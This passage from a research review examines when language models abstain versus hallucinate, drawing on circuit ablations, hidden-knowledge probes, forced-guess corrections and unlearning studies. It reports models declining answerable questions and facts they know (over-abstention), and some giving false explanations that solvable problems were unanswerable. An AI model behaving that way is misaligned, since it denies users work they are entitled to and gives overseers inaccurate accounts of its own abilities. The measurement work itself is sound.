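| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Abstention-promoting |

The component in the second row would be an ideal detector of unanswerable questions, because it does nothing when the model should answer and pushes towards abstention when the model should not answer. Yet the method would label it commitment-promoting. The component in the third row always pushes towards answering, but it gets the opposite label.

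### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues describe a common pattern in which models build up commitment to answering in earlier layers and correct it too weakly in later ones. They compared unanswerable questions on which the model favoured answering with those on which it favoured abstaining. In both groups, contributions were positive until about 80% of the way through the network. They then turned sharply negative when the model favoured abstaining, but when it favoured answering they kept rising until about 90% and then fell.

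The positions of the labelled components also fit this pattern. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in the first 60%, 70% and 80% of the network. On average, the abstention-promoting components were deeper than the commitment-promoting ones by 13% of the network in Gemma 3 12B and 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

A model could detect early that a passage lacks the answer, even if the contribution to the margin appears late. The margin counts only what each component adds directly to the final token scores. If an early component detected the missing answer and passed this information to a late component, which then produced the word "Unfortunately", the margin would count only the late component's contribution.

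### Removing and amplifying components

Nguyen and colleagues next removed each group of components and counted how often the margin changed sign on held-out questions.

| Components removed | Changed to answering | Changed to abstaining | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

In the second row, removing the commitment-promoting components made nine of the ten models favour answering more often, the opposite of what the label suggests. It also damaged the models' ability to separate the two kinds of question, far more than removing the same number of random components did (−0.069). The researchers conclude that these components maintain the separation. This would make sense if many of them resemble the detector in the example above, since removing such a detector removes a reason to abstain.

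The first row depends heavily on two models. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 53% of decisions to answering in Llama 3.2 3B and 45% in Phi-4-mini. In the other eight models, removing them changed an average of 9.2% of decisions to answering and 9.5% to abstaining. These components therefore don't suppress answering in every model.

Amplifying the components produced effects closer to what their labels predict. Tripling the output of commitment-promoting components cut false abstentions from 32% to 21% and raised false answers from 30% to 42%. Tripling the output of abstention-promoting components cut false answers from 30% to 20% and raised false abstentions from 32% to 42%. At moderate strengths, amplifying either group can therefore reduce one kind of error, but it increases the other.

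The researchers also multiplied the components' outputs by 10, 100 and 1,000. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so a component amplified this much outweighs everything else in the hidden state. Amplifying commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate false answers. The researchers infer that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee abstention on its own.

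The definition of the margin could explain this more simply, because it counts all but 17 tokens in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. If extreme amplification just scrambles the output, the top token will almost always fall outside those 17 and be counted as an answer. In seven of the ten models, amplifying the abstention-promoting components by a factor of 1,000 changed the rate of false answers by no more than half a percentage point. Scrambled output could produce that result.

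### A policy trained on the circuit

A system can also use the contributions of individual components to help decide when to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a question is answerable from the circuit's contributions (16 to 64 numbers per question) and a few summary statistics. The system abstains if the predicted probability that the question is answerable is too low.

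This policy made the right decision on 81.4% of held-out questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 points. Its AUROC was also 0.082 higher, at 0.864. A linear model on the circuit's contributions achieved 10.6 of those 12.2 points. The same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit reached only about 69% accuracy, so the choice of components matters. HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, averaged about 79%.

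The published recall and accuracy figures also show which errors the policy corrects.

| Dataset | False answers, margin | False answers, policy | False abstentions, margin | False abstentions, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

About four fifths of the gain in accuracy comes from answering questions that the models would have wrongly declined. False answers fell only from 30% to 25% on average, and on MuSiQue they more than doubled. The policy improves decisions about when to answer, but except on KUQ it does little to prevent hallucination.

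Part of the gain may also come from a better threshold. The researchers calibrated the policy's threshold on labelled questions but left the margin's threshold at zero. Tuning the margin's threshold separately for each model and dataset would give a fairer baseline, although a better threshold couldn't explain the rise in AUROC.

The policy did transfer to new datasets. Without further training, it beat the zero threshold on HotpotQA and SelfAware for all twelve models tested, with an average gain of 6.9 points. The twelve included Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which the researchers found new circuits and trained new policies on the original datasets. These results make it unlikely that the policies rely only on cues specific to their training sets, but the researchers did not include a question-only baseline like Kazei's.

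### Two questionable hallucinations

Nguyen and colleagues give two examples of what they call unsupported commitment. In one, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which the dataset labels an unsolved research problem. The model replied that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring. Its margin was +7.94, mostly because one feed-forward block at layer 19 contributed +8.27.

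In the other example, Ministral 3 3B received a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. When asked whose key figures mostly returned to parliament, the model replied that Labour's did not. The circuit that the researchers singled out favoured abstention, with contributions totalling −5.22, but the full margin was +1.37, so the push towards answering came from outside the circuit.

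Neither reply is a clear hallucination. The first is a reasonable answer to a vague question. The second is true according to the passage and contradicts the question's false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count that as an abstention. Some of the 27% may therefore be replies that many people would accept.

### A failure of control or of knowledge?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that hallucination is a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model has information that the question is unanswerable but doesn't act on it. Their best evidence is the policy's higher AUROC, which shows that individual components contain information about answerability that is partly lost when the network adds their outputs together.

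But an average signal doesn't show that the model had the information in each case where it wrongly answered. The researchers count every unanswerable question with a positive margin as unsupported commitment, without checking whether that question produced a signal to abstain. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.811 means their averages are about 1.25 standard deviations apart. Even the best cut-off would then misclassify about 27% of each group.

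The observed error rates were 27% and 29%, so on average the models made about as many errors as one would expect from a noisy signal with a well-placed cut-off. But the cut-offs were badly placed on individual datasets, and those cases do look like failures of control. On MuSiQue, though, the models erred by abstaining too readily.

Behavioural evidence for a control failure comes from asking about the same concept in two ways. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of replies when asked what such a concept means, but in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. Models can therefore probably identify some concepts as fictitious and still define them on request. The comparison isn't perfect, because asking whether a concept exists itself invites doubt.

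*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain on unsolvable ones. The doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in written reasoning also suggest this gap, and they are easier to interpret than probe results because anyone can read them.

The choice of questions limits the claim. In all three datasets, the answer either doesn't exist or is missing from the prompt, so the results don't show what happens when an answer exists but the model never learned it. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, a category that includes most mistakes about obscure people, places and works. For those questions, the model may have no usable signal. Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states in Llama-3-8B barely distinguished some false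 associations from correct answers, so at least some hallucinations seem to involve more than a failure to act on internal signals.

### Does abstention or answering come first?

The account of early commitment seems to conflict with what Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku declines to answer unless something overrides that default, whereas the ten open models seem to answer by default.

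The two accounts could both be right. They concern different models and questions. An unanswerable question often mentions familiar things, such as multiple sclerosis or the Labour Party, and recognising these could switch off a model's default to abstain early in its processing. A later signal that the question has no answer, or that the passage doesn't contain it, would then have to switch abstention back on. This sequence could appear in the final token scores as early commitment and late correction.

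The ablation results make it hard to map one circuit directly onto the other. Inhibiting the "known answer" features could make Haiku decline. If the commitment-promoting components played the same role in the open models, removing them should also have produced more abstentions. Instead, removing them shifted nine of the ten models further towards answering. Either these components do something different from Haiku's "known answer" features, or the open models do not decline by default.

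Defaults may also differ between models, as Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B suggest, and between types of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favoured abstention on 74% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue but on only 29% of those in KUQ. To compare the accounts directly, researchers could give one model questions that vary both in how familiar the name is and in whether the answer is available. If recognition causes the early commitment, familiar names should raise the early contributions to the margin even when the answer is missing.

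## How can abstention be told apart from ignorance?

Rewording a prompt can turn an answer into an abstention. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same facts in different ways. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Of about 200 sampled failures on facts that the model got right under another wording, 38 were uncertain replies of this kind.

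Abstention is therefore not enough to show that a model doesn't know the answer. Models can also lack knowledge without abstaining. The largest Qwen3 and Bielik models that Brzezinka tested answered every question about invented people and places.

The reply about Barrow may still be accurate in a narrower sense. Jiang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token scores. At the most favourable layer before the last, the right answer's first token scored highest in 78% of successful cases but only 31% of failures, averaged across types of fact. In most failures, the model seems not to have retrieved the fact under that wording, although another wording shows that its weights contain it.

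### A measure of hidden knowledge

To show that a model has a fact it doesn't express, researchers need a measure that works for both outputs and hidden states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question, score each one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

An *external* score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an *internal* score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

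Here is an example with invented scores, for the question of which city the Empire State Building is in.

| Candidate | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | no | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| New York City | yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| NYC | yes | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Boston | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Philadelphia | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The external score puts both right answers above Boston and Philadelphia but below Chicago, so it orders four pairs correctly and K is 4/6, or 0.67. The internal score orders all six correctly, so K is 1. The relative gap is 0.33/0.67, or 50%.

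The study used about 1,700 questions and the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the correct answer from their database if it wasn't among them. They tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

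The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and beat the best external score by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative (a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 is a 40% gap), so the result doesn't mean that 40% of the facts are hidden.

P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. A model can evidently confirm some answers that it fails to produce, if someone proposes them. The Volvo B58 example had two right candidates and four wrong ones, which make eight right-wrong pairs. The probability of generating each answer ordered three pairs correctly, P(True) ordered five, and the probe ordered all eight.

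### Answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so these correct answers probably had probabilities below 0.3%.

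Repeated sampling is limited by which answers the model generates. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions on average, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, the same method reached 32.0%. Sampling alone missed most of this possible gain because the model almost never generated the answers that the probe would have chosen.

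Two reasonable tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same abstention. When a model says "I don't know" to one of these questions, sampling finds no sign of the fact, so the abstention looks warranted. But the internal score ranks the fact first, which makes the same reply look like over-abstention.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

The probe is a trained classifier, so Gekhman and colleagues took precautions to keep it from learning the facts during its own training. They removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also removed people who were the subject of a question in one set and the answer in the other. The probe is linear, with one weight for each entry of the hidden state, so it can't store who married whom for hundreds of people it has never seen. Its performance was also nearly the same with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

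They also tried to stop the probe from learning only which questions the model finds easy. They trained it on questions the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question, so the probe had to use something about the answers to tell them apart.

These precautions don't rule out a subtler form of the objection. The right answers in the training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. A probe could therefore partly learn to recognize the format of a database entry, which would help it pick out a correct answer added by hand to a list of sampled ones. Experimenters could check this by including wrong candidates that are correct answers to *other* questions, since these have the same format. If the probe still ranked the right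 answer first, format would not explain the result.

The comparison also favours the probe because, unlike P(True), the probe was trained on labelled examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that worked examples improve P(True), so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, but the study tried only three external scores. The evidence that these models hold more knowledge than they express is good, but the 40% figure probably depends heavily on the choice of scores.

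### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Hidden states are available only for open models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for a similar gap using replies alone, which let them include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and applied two standards to each:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it can supply it after reading the original article up to that point. Either of two tasks is enough, one a sentence to complete and the other a question.
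- A model *knows* a fact if it answers all four of a set of questions without the article. Two ask for the fact in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

In each case, a model passes if more than half of the gradable replies out of eight are right. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without a reasoning step, and 11 to 12% with one.

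Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to have encoded a fact but all four questions to know it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question, it would count as having encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but as knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the tasks and questions were equally hard. In practice, results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it could still be considerable.

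Comparisons are safer when they apply the same rule to both sides. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning, a gap of 21 points. Reverse questions were harder for nearly all the models, but not when the researchers offered a choice of answers, which shows that the models could recognise facts they couldn't produce.

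Reasoning let models designed for it recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. So when a model answers "I don't know" without reasoning, that is weak evidence that it has not encoded the fact.

### Errors about known facts

A wrong answer, like an abstention, can come from a model that knows the fact or from one that doesn't. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these two kinds of hallucination in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on two sets of general questions. They counted a model as knowing a fact if its greedy answer and five sampled answers were all correct, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They set aside the cases in between.

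They then asked about the known facts again in four settings. The table shows the range of error rates across the three models.

| What came before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for factual, precise answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request written in the voice of some character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about two students, with spelling mistakes | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
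| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Even asking for accuracy could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mistral normally answered that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but when asked to be accurate, it answered the Pacific.

The lowest rates may partly reflect imperfect knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time would pass all six attempts 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and would still be wrong on 5% of later attempts. The much higher rates after wrong examples are harder to explain this way.

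The two kinds of error also differ in how often rewording the prompt corrects them, because rewording can sometimes bring out a fact the model has but can't supply a missing one. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. Depending on the model and setting, this corrected 9 to 51% of the errors about known facts, but at most 3.2% of those about missing facts.

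Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model is often certain even when it gets a fact it knows wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by how much sampled answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors about known facts still fell on the certain side.

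Any cut-off leaves some errors on the wrong side unless the separation is perfect, so the recurrence of the same errors across settings is more informative. When the researchers compared high-certainty errors from two settings, 27% of those for Llama on TriviaQA appeared in both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Chat tuning made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A rule that abstains whenever certainty is low would miss these errors.

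### Four ways to test an "I don't know"

When a chat model declines to answer a factual question, experimenters can check whether it stores the fact by rephrasing the question, sampling more replies, offering a choice of answers or requiring a best guess.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B didn't answer correctly at first. They tried up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and decoding settings. They checked that the paraphrases gave no hints and didn't make the right answer more likely on average. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

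| Result across all attempts | Answer-only instructions | One instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, unsure at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right, never unsure | 36% | 4% |

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" hardly changed how many questions they could get right, but it moved most of the persistent errors into the middle row. This suggests that many confident errors depend on an instruction that doesn't allow for an unsure answer. However, a single unsure reply puts a question in that row, so the 32% doesn't measure how often these models would abstain in use.

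*Sampling again* means drawing more replies to the same prompt. If the same correct answer keeps appearing among the abstentions, the model has probably stored the fact. If the replies name a different person each time and one is right, that answer is more likely a lucky guess.

*Offering options* tests recognition. Calderon and colleagues use reverse questions to show that recognition can succeed where recall fails. The options must not include any that let the model abstain again, such as "none of these".

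*Requiring a best guess* means asking a model the same questions twice, first allowing it to abstain and then not. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. It varies the first instruction to make models more or less cautious, then tells them to answer everything in the second pass. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the instruction to answer everything also states that abstaining will count as incorrect, while other versions give partial credit for abstaining.

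*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same design to study what abstention depends on. Models answer 1,000 four-option questions, then see them again with the option to abstain. The analysis accounts for each question's topic and its difficulty for GPT-4o, estimated from 20 attempts, to test whether a model's abstentions depend on its own first-round confidence or only on features that make a question hard for any model.

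Intervening on hidden states is a poor substitute for these tests. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B away from abstaining, the model mostly gave wrong answers, which could mean either that it lacked the facts or that the intervention disrupted recall.

### Correcting for luck

Forced answers include lucky guesses. Suppose a model declines N questions with m options each, knows K of them and guesses evenly on the rest. The expected number of right answers when it has to choose is

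R = K + (N − K)/m, which gives K = (mR − N)/(m − 1)

If a model declines 100 four-option questions and then gets 40 right when required to answer them, K, the number of answers it knew, is (160 − 100)/3, or 20. Those 20 known answers plus correct guesses on a quarter of the other 80 make 40. About 20 of the 100 abstentions were therefore unnecessary.

The estimate of K is rough at this sample size. The number of lucky guesses among 80 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.9, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 5.2 and a 95% range of roughly 10 to 30.

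The share of abstentions that were unnecessary also differs from the over-abstention rate, which is the share of known facts that the model declines to give. Suppose the model answered another 100 questions without being forced and got 70 right. By the same formula, it knew 60 of those answers. It therefore knew 80 facts in total and declined to give 20 of them, so its over-abstention rate is 25%, while 20% of its abstentions were unnecessary.

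Open-ended questions have no fixed number of options, but a model can still guess correctly when a few answers are common. One way to estimate how often this happens is to compare each forced answer with the correct answer to a different question of the same type. If 5% of the guessed birthplaces match the birthplace of the person in the other question, about 5% of the forced answers may be right by coincidence.

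### How often tuned models decline what they know

The updated version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems. The model must decide whether a conclusion is true or false given some statements, and every problem has a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it 34.5% of the time on average and lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points.

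The researchers then gave the models the declined problems again without the extra option, and the models got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the formula gives K = 2 × 66 − 100, or about 32 in every 100. On this estimate, the models could solve roughly a third of the problems they declined, far fewer than the 66% suggests. The other two thirds of the abstentions may well have been warranted.

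Much of the effect came from offering a third option. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" produced almost as many abstentions, and in one reply the model described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the problem was unanswerable. Every problem was in fact answerable, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether it could have answered.

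These are reasoning problems, so the result doesn't directly apply to stored facts. The same models abstained at most 2.5% of the time when given "Unknown" as an option on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline many factual questions that it used to answer correctly, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons for this:

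- *Static conflict.* Two questions with similar hidden states get different targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. The model can't separate them well, so it declines some questions like the first.
- *Dynamic conflict.* A model can come to know a fact during fine-tuning while the target for that question remains "I don't know". The label was right at the start but becomes wrong.

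Other published rates mix over-abstention with warranted abstention. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluates fine-tuned models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but a particular model may never have learned the answer to an answerable question, so declining it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* has the same problem. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on about 1% of all questions, far less often than ChatGPT Astra, but without a second pass that forces an answer, we can't tell how many of Astra's abstentions were on facts it had learned.

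### Suppressed and erased facts

Developers sometimes want a model to withhold a fact, for instance because it is private or dangerous. They can train the model to decline to answer, or they can use *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove the fact. Unlearning may leave the fact *erased*, meaning the weights no longer hold it, or only *suppressed*, meaning the weights still hold it but the model no longer states it. The model may say "I don't know" in either case.

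Training a model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions could plausibly suppress what it knows without erasing it, because the model can lower its training loss by changing when it abstains and doesn't have to forget the facts.

The measure K gives a way to state the difference. These values are invented.

| State of the fact | External K | Internal K |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.95 |
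| Suppressed | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Erased | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Erasure should bring both values to about 0.5, the value for random ranking. An external K of 0.05 would mean that the model consistently ranks the right answer near the bottom, which it could hardly do without some information about which answer is right. Even a model that lacks the fact will rank more plausible answers higher, so the best reference point is a similar model that was never trained on that fact.

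There is little direct evidence here on how often unlearning suppresses facts without erasing them. Gekhman and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Gottesman and Geva and one by Patil and colleagues, as signs that a fine-tuned model can fail to recall a fact while its hidden states still carry information about it. They describe such findings as hints of hidden knowledge, not a systematic demonstration. They also raise the possibility that when a model memorises new facts in fine-tuning and then misses ones it had known, this accidental loss makes the old facts inaccessible without erasing them.

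Telling abstention apart from ignorance matters for safety and privacy because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, undisclosed knowledge is a risk if it surfaces unexpectedly. An "I don't know" answer is therefore weak evidence that developers have removed the information from the model.

### What each test cannot show

- *Rephrasing* can't prove that a fact is missing, because the next paraphrase might bring it out. Nor does one success prove that the fact is there. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing correctly each time, it will do so at least once in 18% of cases over ten paraphrases and in 45% over thirty. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the median success rate on questions that rephrasing rescued was only about 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

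- *Sampling again* shows what the model can produce under one prompt. It can't rule out a fact that the model would recognise, as the answers that never came up in 1,000 draws show.

- *Offering options* can't show that the model could have produced the answer unaided. It also can't separate knowledge from good guessing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), six models answered 48 to 67% of reading-comprehension questions correctly after the experimenters removed the passage, although each question has four options. If a model can rule out two of four options on every question, it gets half of them right, and the luck correction credits it with knowing a third of the answers outright when it knows none.

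- *Requiring a best guess* gives a total, not a list. An estimate that 20 of 100 declined questions were known doesn't identify them, because the 40 right answers include about 20 lucky ones. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help, since known answers should survive the change more often than guesses.

- *Scoring hidden states* shows that a classifier can pick out the right answer once someone has supplied it. It can't show that the model uses this information when it decides whether to reply.

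None of these tests identifies why a model abstained. Brzezinka suspected, for example, that Gemma-4-12B abstained partly out of caution about biographies. If a model like this gave the right answer when forced to respond, the test would show that it had the fact, but not whether it first declined because recall failed or because the question was about a person.
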